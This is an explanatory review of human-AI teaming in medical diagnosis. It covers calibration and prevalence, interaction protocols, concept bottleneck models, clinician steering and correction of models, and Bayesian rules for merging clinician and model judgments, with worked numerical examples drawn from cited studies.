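# Human-AI teaming in medical diagnosis and the lessons of interactive image classification

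## Diagnosis as a classification task shared with a model

In human-AI teaming for medical diagnosis, a clinician and a machine-learning model work on the same diagnostic question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. Developers train the model on past cases, and it usually outputs a label, a probability or a mark on an image. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define teaming broadly, as people and AI agents working interdependently toward shared objectives. For diagnosis, it is enough to define a human-AI team more narrowly, as a person and a model that both contribute to one decision, and to measure the team by the accuracy of that decision.

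Researchers usually treat diagnosis as classification, which means choosing one label from a fixed set without knowing which is correct. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the patient either has the disease or does not. Before anyone examines the patient, the best estimate of the probability of disease is its prevalence, the share of the relevant population that has it. The physician then contributes evidence from training, experience, the consultation and test results, and the model contributes evidence from textbooks and the records of earlier patients. The physician combines the two and picks a label. There are separate penalties for a false positive, which labels a healthy person ill, and a false negative, which misses the disease.

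Treating diagnosis as classification leaves out much of medicine, including deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order beforehand, and choosing a treatment afterwards. Research has concentrated on diagnostic interpretation, which fits this description best. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and placed 88 under diagnostic interpretation and 26 under treatment decisions. They also found that few studies measured whether a better diagnosis changed the patient's care.

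### What an alarm is worth

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test, a model or a radiologist separates the ill from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A clinician cannot work out from these two numbers alone how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, because that also depends on the disease's prevalence.

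In a group of 1,000 patients where the prevalence of a disease is 1%, 10 patients have it. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of them, but it also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy patients, or 99. Only 9 of the 108 flagged patients, about 8%, are ill. The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Labeling every patient healthy would be correct for 990 but would detect no disease, so accuracy alone means little when a disease is rare.

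Prevalence is even lower in breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts it at about 0.5% in European programmes that screen women every two years. Radiologists in breast screening work at a specificity much higher than 90%. In the control arm of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, radiologists using conventional double reading recalled about 2% of women and found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so roughly one in four recalled women had cancer.

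A model's sensitivity and specificity also depend on where its users set the cut-off for an alarm. Sossavi and colleagues tabulate a 2023 simulation by Elhakim and colleagues on 257,671 Danish screening examinations, in which a model replaced one of the two radiologists. At a cut-off of about 9.57 on the model's risk score, the model and the remaining radiologist together found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 3.36% of women. At about 9.71, they found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. The better setting depends on how many false alarms a programme will accept to catch one more cancer.

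Prevalence matters for reading experiments too, since many of them use far more diseased cases than a clinic would see. Sossavi and colleagues excluded data sets with more than 10% cancers unless the results had been re-weighted. At 50% prevalence, the model in the worked example gives 450 true alarms and 50 false ones. A clinician who learned to trust alarms in that experiment would trust them too much in screening, where a larger share of alarms are false.

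Many models give a probability with their answer. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time on the answers it gives at 80% confidence. In the example with 1% prevalence, the correct probability to show beside an alarm is 8%. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same model gives 90 true and 90 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so the correct probability is 50%, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. A model can therefore be well calibrated in one hospital and badly calibrated in another.

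Calibration alone does not make a model useful. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of cases, where the stated probability has to match the true average within each group. If the only group is "all patients" and 1% of them have the disease, a model that answers 1% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but does not help a clinician tell who has it. The finer the groups in which the match holds, the more useful the probability is to the clinician.

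### Better than the clinician, or better than both

Augmentation means that the team is more accurate than the person alone, while complementarity means that it is also more accurate than the model alone.

Suppose a clinician working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, and a model working alone diagnoses 90. If they work together and the clinician makes the final decision, the number of correct diagnoses is the model's 90, plus the wrong answers the clinician corrects, minus the right answers the clinician overturns.

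| Wrong model answers corrected (of 10) | Right model answers overturned (of 90) | Team score | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 92 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 86 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 16 | 76 | No | No |

In the middle row, the clinician diagnoses six more cases correctly with the model than alone, but the patients would have done even better if nobody had overruled the model. Amin and colleagues call the last row impairment, because assistance has made the clinician worse.

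Complementarity requires doctors' overrides to correct more diagnoses than they spoil, which gets harder as models improve. If a model is right in 98 of 100 cases, a doctor can correct only two errors but could wrongly override 98 correct diagnoses. Information that the model lacks could help the doctor choose which diagnoses to override. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years and knows things about them that no database holds.

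Testing for complementarity requires measuring the performance of the clinician alone, the model alone and the team, but many studies leave out the model alone. Of the 88 diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 67 compared clinicians working with and without a model, and only 36 of those also reported how the model did by itself. The other 31 can show augmentation at most. Augmentation is the result that matters when a clinician must make the decision anyway, but a hospital that could let the model decide some cases alone needs to know whether the clinician's involvement makes those decisions better or worse.

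### Who sees what, and when

The same clinician and model can work together in different ways. An interaction protocol is the order and form in which they receive the case, exchange answers and settle the decision. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, a 2021 study of radiologists, uses the term for everything from simple voting to a rich exchange between teammates. Five families of protocols cover most of what researchers have tried.

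- Model first. The model analyses the case and the clinician then judges its output. In the strict form that radiologists call first-reader use, as *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes it, the radiologist's diagnosis rests on the candidates that the model has marked.
- Clinician first. The clinician reaches a view unaided, then sees the model's answer and may revise. Radiologists call this second-reader use. It preserves an independent opinion, at the price of a second look.
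- Both at once. The clinician reads the case with the model's output on the screen. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, several studies found this quicker than second-reader use, with slightly poorer performance. In a variant from breast screening the two read in parallel without conferring, and another radiologist settles any disagreement.
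- Repeated exchange. Information passes back and forth before anyone decides. This family includes interactive classification, in which a person gives the model information or corrections about the case at hand and the model updates its answer.
- Sorting of cases. A rule decides how much human attention each case gets. In the MASAI trial, examinations with the model's top risk score went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. Other screening schemes clear the lowest-risk examinations with no human reading at all.

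Different fields use different labels for these protocols. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, call a protocol "AI-first" when the case and the model's answer appear together, which a radiologist would call concurrent reading. Using that broad definition, they found 67 model-first protocols and 28 clinician-first ones (or person-first, outside medicine) among the 131 interaction sequences they extracted from 105 studies in medicine and other fields. Only nine sequences let the user adjust the model, and in four of those the user's feedback was used to improve the model later and did not change the current answer. The pattern in healthcare was similar, with 14 model-first sequences, four clinician-first and three with user adjustments. The search ended in June 2023, too early to include most work on conversational language models.

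For something more recent there is the classification of registered clinical trials that Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) published as *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* in September 2026. They took 15 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, and had two human reviewers and six language models rate each record against six configurations:

- the model produces an output and a human decides;
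- a human decides and then considers the model's output;
- the two exchange information repeatedly;
- several people or several models take part;
- humans oversee what the model does;
- the model acts without oversight.

A trial could fall under more than one. By consensus 13 of the 15 were model-first.

That number supports the word "common" but little more. Woolley and colleagues chose the trials by hand for variety and deliberately included records that were hard to classify. Few of the trials were about diagnosis. Six of the eight raters were language models, and in six trials the humans and the language models disagreed on whether the protocol was model-first. Clinician-first protocols may be more frequent than they appear, because the records often do not make the order clear. For that configuration, 47 of the 120 ratings were "uncertain", more than for any other. The 15 trials came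 from a random sample of 100 AI-related records described in *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026). In that sample, the human raters found 32 records in which health professionals interacted with a model and another 34 in which a model was used but nobody interacted with it.

The usual order also varies by specialty. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, found nine studies that tested radiologists together with a model. Five put the radiologist first and two put the model first. Model-first protocols still dominate in both broader counts, and few medical studies let the clinician steer the model during a case.

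### Why so much of the evidence comes from birds

Much of the direct evidence on steering therefore comes from photographs of birds, particularly CUB-200, a public collection of labelled images covering 200 species. Many of the species look alike, so identifying them takes attention to detail, as reading a scan does. A cardinal and a summer tanager can both be red all over, for example, and the beak helps to tell them apart. The details also have everyday names, such as "striped chest", which give a person and a model terms they can both use when working on a case. Such features are called concepts when a model detects them on the way to its answer; a medical example is "lung opacity". Every photograph also comes with a known answer, whereas establishing the truth about a shadow on a lung may take a biopsy or months of follow-up.

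Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit as study participants in large numbers, and Gomez and colleagues found that 60 of the 108 decision tasks in their review used people without expertise. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, collected 1,400 decisions from 18 volunteers, most of them graduate students in machine learning. For each decision, a volunteer saw a photograph, the model's answer and an explanation, then accepted or rejected the answer.

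This convenience makes the task less realistic. Nguyen and colleagues used 600 photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, so random guessing would score 50%. No hospital would keep a model that was wrong half the time, and watching for rare errors is a different task from judging photographs when the model is wrong about half of them. The birds were also well centred and clearly visible, while small tumours often are not.

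How the team should be organised is disputed, even before any experimental results are considered. Nalisnick and colleagues trace most designs to three workflows (assistance, combination and delegation), each with a counterpart in medicine. In assistance, the clinician decides every case and can question and correct the model along the way. In combination, the clinician and model judge each case separately, and a fixed rule merges their answers. In delegation, each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

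## The case for clinicians who decide and can steer the model

Doctors' organisations in the United States defend the assistance workflow, in which the clinician decides every case. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which puts the software in a supporting role. When its delegates adopted new policies on physician oversight in June 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal medicine, agrees. Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) wrote for the college in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* that AI "should complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning. ACP (2026) repeated in August that doctors should use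 AI in ways that "preserve physician judgment".

One argument for letting doctors decide is that they have information the model lacks, such as a patient's recent surgery or weight loss. Daneshvar and colleagues warn that incomplete or flawed inputs lead to flawed outputs, and they want physicians to be able to override what a system offers by default. Doctors can also notice when the output does not fit the patient in the room and report the error to the developer.

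A right to overrule the model protects patients only if their doctor notices that something is wrong. Daneshvar and colleagues themselves cite evidence that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do, and that training hardly changes this.

Responsibility is a separate argument for giving doctors the final say, because it does not depend on accuracy. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask a doctor to explain it, and doctors have a professional duty, and in some places a legal one, to stand behind their decisions. But a doctor who signs off on outputs she can neither check nor change takes the blame for the model's mistakes without being able to prevent them. The argument from responsibility is therefore also a reason to let doctors check and change the outputs.

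Emanuel and colleagues challenged this position in *JAMA* in August 2026, arguing that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks, including differential diagnosis. According to the summary in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they exempted radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The case for giving clinicians the final say is therefore strongest in image reading, where researchers also developed the steering methods described here.

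### Why a veto is not enough

A clinician who has the final say but no other control can only accept or reject the model's answer. Suppose a model grades a patient's knee arthritis as severe, partly because it has detected a bone spur, and the radiologist sees that the "spur" is an artefact of the X-ray. She does not know what grade the model would have given without this error. She can either accept a grade she distrusts or grade the knee herself, discarding everything the model measured correctly about the rest of the joint.

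If the clinician can instead tell the model that there is no spur, it recomputes the grade and keeps its other findings. The new grade combines her fact about this patient with weights the model learned from thousands of others. This matters most when there are more than two possible answers. Correcting a single finding can then lead to the right diagnosis even if she doesn't know what it is, whereas a veto does so only if she already knows.

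Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) add in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that the features that point to an answer are often easier to recognise than the answer itself. Many people can say what colour a bird's wings are but cannot name its species. Similarly, a general practitioner who sees few melanomas may describe a skin lesion accurately but struggle to diagnose it.

### Letting the model choose the questions

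Steve Branson and colleagues built an early system on this idea in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010). It works like twenty questions, except that the program also has a picture of what it has to guess. An image model gives each class a starting probability, and the program then asks the user questions, choosing at each step the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues extended the system in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (2014), which sets out the mathematics in full. They built it for birds and tested it with 27 people, but the mathematics is not specific to birds.

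An invented skin lesion can stand in for the bird. From the photograph, the image model gives melanoma a probability of 0.5, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, often waxy growth) 0.3 and an ordinary mole 0.2. One available question is whether the surface looks waxy. Suppose developers know from earlier cases that clinicians answer "yes" for 10% of melanomas, 80% of keratoses and 10% of moles. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

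P(diagnosis | answer) = P(answer | diagnosis) × P(diagnosis) / P(answer)

The program multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the answer under that diagnosis, then divides each product by their total so that the results sum to 1. For a "yes", the total is 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.31.

| Diagnosis | Before | Chance of "yes" | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
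| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Mole | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

To decide whether to ask the question, the program calculates how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The entropy starts at 1.49 bits and would fall to 0.97 after a "yes" or 1.21 after a "no". Weighting these two values by the probabilities of the answers (0.31 and 0.69) gives an expected entropy of 1.14 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.35 bits.

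A second question is whether the lesion has more than one colour. Clinicians answer "yes" for 70% of melanomas, 50% of keratoses and 30% of moles. The same calculation gives a gain of only 0.07 bits, so the program asks about the surface first. After the answer, it recalculates the gain of every remaining question. The 2014 system could choose from 312 yes/no questions, 29 multiple-choice questions, and 15 questions answered by clicking on a part of the bird.

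The method allows for wrong answers. The 10% chance of a "yes" for melanoma covers both melanomas that do look waxy and clinicians who misjudge the surface. If the program treated answers as infallible, a mistaken "yes" could rule melanoma out for good. In the example, melanoma still has a probability of 0.16, and later answers can raise it. Suppose the clinician next reports that the lesion has grown recently, an answer that has a 0.7 chance if the lesion is a melanoma, 0.2 if it is a keratosis and 0.1 if it is a mole. The probability of melanoma rises to 0.41. A single photograph cannot show recent growth, so this answer adds the kind of knowledge that the AMA and the ACP want the doctor to contribute.

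Branson and colleagues collected responses from online workers to estimate how people answer questions. The workers could also mark each answer as a guess, probable or definite. A hospital would need similar records of its own clinicians' answers to its own questions.

Information gain would suit medicine poorly because it treats all uncertainty alike. Telling a mole from a keratosis counts as much as telling a mole from a melanoma, although only the second distinction can save a life. A medical version of the method would have to weight the diagnoses by the harm a mistake would do. This looks feasible, since Branson and colleagues already describe one alternative criterion, the user's expected time.

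The other assumption is harder to repair. The basic version of the program assumes that the user's answer depends only on the class, not on the particular image, so it treats the answer as new evidence. But the image model may have given keratosis a probability of 0.3 because the surface looked waxy in the photograph. If the clinician then confirms that the surface is waxy, the program counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. Questions about information that isn't in the image, such as the patient's history, largely avoid this problem.

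### Correcting a concept

Answers in twenty questions sit beside the image model's output and leave its inner workings alone. A concept bottleneck model lets the user change a step of the computation itself. Koh and colleagues split the model into two parts. The first part, g, turns the image x into a list of concept values, and the second part, f, turns the list into the answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

When a clinician changes one or more of the values, the model runs its second part again on the new list:

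ŷ = f(corrected concepts)

A hypothetical melanoma model uses two concepts, an irregular pigment network and streaks, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its second part computes a score of −2 + 2 × network + 2 × streaks and converts it into a probability with the standard logistic function. If the model detects both, the score is 2 and the probability of melanoma is 88%. The clinician sees that the "streaks" are hairs lying across the lesion and sets that value to 0, without having to know how much weight streaks should carry. The score falls to 0 and the probability to 50%.

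This works only because f receives nothing except the list. A model that predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side could show the clinician the same list, but editing it would not change the diagnosis. If the image reaches f by some other route, the hairs may still influence the diagnosis after she has ruled them out.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays and on birds. The knee data had 36,369 examples with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the model predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird data were the 11,788 photographs of the CUB collection, with 112 concepts. When nobody corrected them, the bottleneck models did as well as ordinary ones on the knees but worse on the birds, where they misclassified 20% to 24% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary model.

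Corrections then helped on both tasks. On the knee task, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the bird task, a large gain required correcting several groups of related concepts, partly because Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the photograph.

In these tests, a program made the corrections by copying the right values from the data set's labels, though dermatologists have since edited concepts themselves in separate experiments. The corrections were especially helpful on the bird images because Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept values. Each correction therefore gave the model a typical trait of the right species, provided that the relevant body part was visible. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic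 for this reason.

The knee result deserves more weight because most of the concept values came from a single radiologist, as they would in a clinic, and two knees with the same grade could have different values. Koh and colleagues took it as a hint that a radiologist using such a model might outperform either alone, but said careful human studies would be needed to show this. However, radiologists use the findings these concepts describe to assign the arthritis grade, so supplying the right findings brings the model closer to the right grade partly by definition. Few diagnoses follow so directly from a short list of visible signs.

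Correcting a model's concept values can also make it less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model to put far more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its concept values with the true ones. The value labelled "bone spur" had come to include other information that the model used to predict the grade. Among the other models, the one whose grade predictor was trained on true concept values did best when all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly worse than the alternatives when none were. To choose between these models, a hospital would have to guess how often its clinicians will intervene.

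### Pointing at the image

A concept value specifies what is in an image, but a clinician may object to where the evidence comes from. *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (Mitsuhara, Fukui et al., 2019) showed that a person could change a model's output by editing its attention map, a grid of weights that determines how much each region of the image counts. The model classified a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football as "soccer ball". When the person editing the map moved the weight onto the dog, the classification changed to "Dalmatian".

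Editors changed the maps of 1,000 everyday photographs that the model had misclassified, and 16.8% of the answers became correct. That is a modest gain, given that the editors knew the correct object and highlighted it. Since every answer started out wrong, the test could not measure how often editing would make a correct answer wrong.

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, brought pointing and concepts together for medical images. Their model imitates a radiologist who compares an X-ray with an atlas of typical findings. For tuberculosis, the atlas holds 100 reference examples for each of 14 concepts. Each example is a list of numbers that describes a small patch of a training image. The model then works as follows:

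1. It divides the new X-ray into a grid of patches and measures how closely each patch resembles each reference example. This produces a similarity map S, with a value for every position (h, w).
2. It takes the highest value on each map as the score for that example.
3. It computes the diagnosis from the scores alone.

For each concept, the doctor sees the best-matching example, the image it came from and the place in the new X-ray that it matched. She can reject a concept, which sets all its scores to zero. She can also draw boxes around regions to use or to ignore. The boxes define a second map, A:

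- A(h, w) = 1 inside a positive box;
- A(h, w) = 0 inside a negative box;
- A(h, w) = α everywhere else, where α is at least 0 and less than 1.

The model multiplies the two maps, position by position, and takes the maximum again:

new score = max over (h, w) of A(h, w) × S(h, w)

Suppose the best match for "opacity" scores 0.8 at a spot over the collarbone, and a shadow in the upper lung scores 0.6. The doctor draws a positive box around the shadow. With α at 0.2, the value Huy and colleagues used, the collarbone match drops to 0.16 and the shadow stays at 0.6, so the "opacity" score now comes from the lung. Evidence outside the box for every other concept shrinks too. For example, a score of 0.7 for "enlarged heart" would drop to 0.14. The diagnosis therefore shifts towards diseases with signs inside the box.

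The formula never raises a similarity, so a positive box works only by lowering similarities in the rest of the image. This is risky if the doctor has missed something, because a real finding that matches at 0.9 but lies outside the box would count for only 0.18. A box around the right place can also do harm if the model matches that place to the wrong concept, so Huy and colleagues let the doctor both reject concepts and draw boxes on the same image.

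They tested these controls on TBX11K, a public set of chest X-rays for detecting tuberculosis. They measured macro F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and gives each class equal weight, however rare. The model alone scored 94.4. Boxes drawn by a person without medical training raised this to 94.5, and boxes drawn by a medical student raised it to 94.7. The student got the highest score, 95.1, by rejecting concepts without drawing any boxes. Using both controls gave 94.9. Boxes taken from the data set's own labels also gave 94.9, which suggests that even perfect boxes would have added only half a point.

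The gains are small partly because the model had little room to improve. The system also requested human input only when the model's two most probable diagnoses differed in probability by less than 0.3, so a few useful corrections would be averaged over many X-rays that received no input. Limiting requests this way is a sensible use of a doctor's time. But the experiment had only one medical student, and it did not compare steering with letting the student overrule the model on the same uncertain cases. The extra 0.7 points could therefore come entirely from the student's knowledge of X-rays rather than from steering.

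Another result from the same work may matter more for medicine. Before any patient's case, a doctor reviewed the atlas and removed 14 of the 1,400 reference examples because they showed something irrelevant to the concept. Macro F1 fell from 94.4 to 94.0, but on X-rays with tuberculosis, the point that contributed most to the diagnosis fell inside the diseased area 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. Huy and colleagues suspect that the original model owed some of its accuracy to shortcuts. If so, the doctor's edit might make the model safer at another hospital, where the shortcuts would not hold, but they did not test it on data from another hospital.

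### What if the clinician's correction is wrong?

The obvious objection is that clinicians make mistakes and are often unsure. The calculations in twenty questions allow for error, but the basic concept bottleneck model makes no such allowance and gives a wrong correction the same weight as a right one.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how real uncertainty affects such models. They recruited 89 people online, each of whom described two birds from the CUB collection on all 28 groups of concepts. Participants could divide probability among several options, so someone who could not quite make out a beak might give 70% to "dagger-shaped" and 30% to "pointed". This produced 4,984 graded answers. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, and a few were very badly calibrated. On average, participants put small probabilities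 too low and large ones too high, often rounding up to certainty.

When Collins and colleagues fed these answers to concept-based models, intervening helped less, and some answers turned a correct classification into a wrong one. This happened even when a selection rule used the right answers to pick the concepts most likely to help. The photographs were harder than average, since the models had misclassified about half of them beforehand. But simulated uncertainty also made corrections less effective on a set of chest X-rays.

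Training the models on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss, but beyond a certain point more uncertainty in training did harm. Collins and colleagues also looked at older annotations in which people had ticked "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Accuracy depended heavily on the number the researchers assigned to "probably". A clinical interface with a "probably" button would have the same problem unless its developers measured how often each clinician was right when choosing it.

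A different response is to request fewer corrections. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide, for each concept in each image, whether to use its own value or request one from a person. In training, every error by the model or the person counts as 1, and every request adds a fixed penalty, λ. Under this scoring, the model should request a value only when its chance of error exceeds the person's by more than λ. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a concept, it should request a value from a person with a 10% chance of error, but not from one with a 25% chance.

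In one example, the model requested a person's input on 5 of the 112 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, including the underparts, which the grass partly covered. The person's answers corrected what would have been a wrong identification. Across the whole bird dataset, however, requesting input gave no advantage once the simulated annotators made realistic mistakes. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that requests help only where the person is more accurate than the model. A clinic would therefore need to know how accurate the model and each clinician are on every concept, since a consultant's accuracy will differ from a trainee's.

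*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly fallible corrections lose their value. The study used generated pictures of robots, with a known rule about body parts determining which of two types each robot belonged to, so the researchers could control every source of error. The program selected the uncertain concepts whose correction was most likely to change the answer. An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with three sources of corrections.

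| Who corrects | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source that is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| A simulated expert, right 80% of the time on each concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Almost all of the benefit of perfect corrections comes from the first one. When a simulated expert who errs one time in five makes the corrections, the first one helps, but later ones undo part of the gain. A likely reason is that the later requests concern concepts the model mostly had right already, and the expert's errors make some of them wrong. Even at their best, the expert and model together did only about as well as the ordinary network.

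The language model was as accurate as the expert on average, yet its corrections made the result slightly worse. It erred mainly on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Similarly, a radiologist's average accuracy is a poor guide to the value of her corrections if she struggles with the same findings as the model she is correcting.

Skirzyński and colleagues also found that correcting a model's concepts can make it less accurate, even when every correction is right. Concept labels are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model write the list of concepts or an image model fill in the labels. With a list written by a language model, replacing every uncertain concept with its true value lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. The model had been relying on extra information in the graded scores of its concept detectors, which a plain "present"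 or "absent" removed. Rounding the model's own scores did similar damage, even though it changed no verdict about whether a concept was present. A developer can run this rounding check before any clinician uses the system.

Steering can still be defended, but only in a narrower form. The model should prompt the clinician about only a few concepts, ones that this clinician is likely to judge better than the model does, and treat the replies as evidence with a known error rate. The developer should first check that accurate corrections improve the model's answers.

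A model's list of concepts will also never be complete. In one of the robot experiments, 40% of the test cases had a type of foot that was missing from the model's list. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Similarly, a doctor may recognise a sign for which the model has no concept. She can't convey that sign by correcting the model's concepts, so she can use it only if she is allowed to overrule the diagnosis.

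## The case for combining independent judgments

In the combination workflow, the doctor makes her own diagnosis instead of steering the model. She can use any sign she recognises, but she does not see the model's answer. A fixed rule then merges her diagnosis with the model's.

Hospital doctors more often pool their opinions by talking, on ward rounds or in tumour boards, where specialists discuss cancer patients. America's National Academy of Medicine has advocated team diagnosis, but *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, a 2019 paper by Barnett and colleagues, noted that there was little evidence that it makes diagnoses more accurate.

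If people's errors are independent, a group can be more accurate when its members judge separately before combining their answers. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly. If they vote without conferring, the majority is right in about 90% of cases, because two of them seldom go wrong on the same patient. If they confer and two of them defer to whoever speaks first, the group is right in only 80%, and its unanimity makes the errors harder to spot. Doctors can defer to a model's answer in the same way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) warns that showing people a model's output can discourage independent judgment.

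When one clinician and one model disagree, neither answer has a majority, so the rule for combining their answers has to weigh each one by how reliable it is.

### A rule for merging two answers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, derived such a rule from Bayes' theorem:

P(label | both answers) ∝ P(label | model) × P(person's answer | label)

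The first factor is the model's calibrated probability. The second comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often this clinician gives each answer when each label is true. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the twenty-questions program, except that the clinician gives a whole diagnosis instead of an answer about one feature.

In a hypothetical case, a model gives a skin lesion a 70% probability of being malignant. A clinician who has not seen this figure answers "benign". In past cases, she has given this answer for 20% of malignant lesions and 85% of benign ones.

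| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Chance she answers "benign" | Product | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 35% |
| Benign | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 65% |

If she had answered "malignant", the merged probability of cancer would have been 93%. Her answer of "benign" makes the merged label benign only when the model's probability of cancer is below about 81%. "Benign" is the more likely label here, but few dermatologists would send a patient home with a 35% chance of cancer, a figure that a vote would not have shown.

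The rule depends heavily on calibration, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. If the model gave 95% for lesions like this one when only 70% of them are malignant, the merged probability would be 82% and the clinician's doubts would hardly count. Kerrigan and colleagues show that, in general, the error rate of the merged answers approaches the model's own when the model is overconfident and the person's when it is underconfident. They correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of its probabilities more or less extreme.

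Estimating the confusion matrix takes cases with a known diagnosis, but perhaps not many. Kerrigan and colleagues started from the assumption that people are mostly right and updated it with data. In their tests, as few as ten labelled images were enough for the merged answers to beat both the human answers and the model's. However, they drew the human answer for each image at random from those of several participants, so the matrix described an average participant. A hospital that wanted to weight each clinician correctly would need a matrix for each of them.

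### Tests on noisy photographs

Most of the evidence for this kind of merging comes from ImageNet-16H, a data set that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) describe in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs of animals and objects in 16 classes, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each with four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people sorted 200 images into the classes and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images.

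Kerrigan and colleagues tested their rule on these answers. The table gives the error rates for one of the networks, VGG-19.

| Noise | Person alone | Model alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Second | 14.1% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| Third | 23.0% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Highest | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

The merged answers achieved complementarity at every level of noise. Even at the highest level, where people were wrong nearly twice as often as the model, adding their answers reduced its errors. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the partners widened. Merging removed 40% of the better partner's errors at the lowest noise level and 11% at the highest. When Kerrigan and colleagues used the model's labels without its probabilities, the merged error rate at the highest noise level was 21.9%, practically the same as the model's own.

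Because almost any second opinion helps, Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person and a model together beat both a pair of people and a pair of models. This is the comparison that matters to a hospital choosing between a model and a second radiologist.

How much two partners gain by combining their judgments depends on how strongly those judgments correlate once the true label is accounted for. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. In their theory, two equally strong partners with correlation ρ have a joint signal strength √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of either alone. Signal strength is how clearly a partner separates the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in their judgment. A second person adds about 8% to signal strength at a correlation of 0.7, while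 an equally good model adds about 20% at 0.4.

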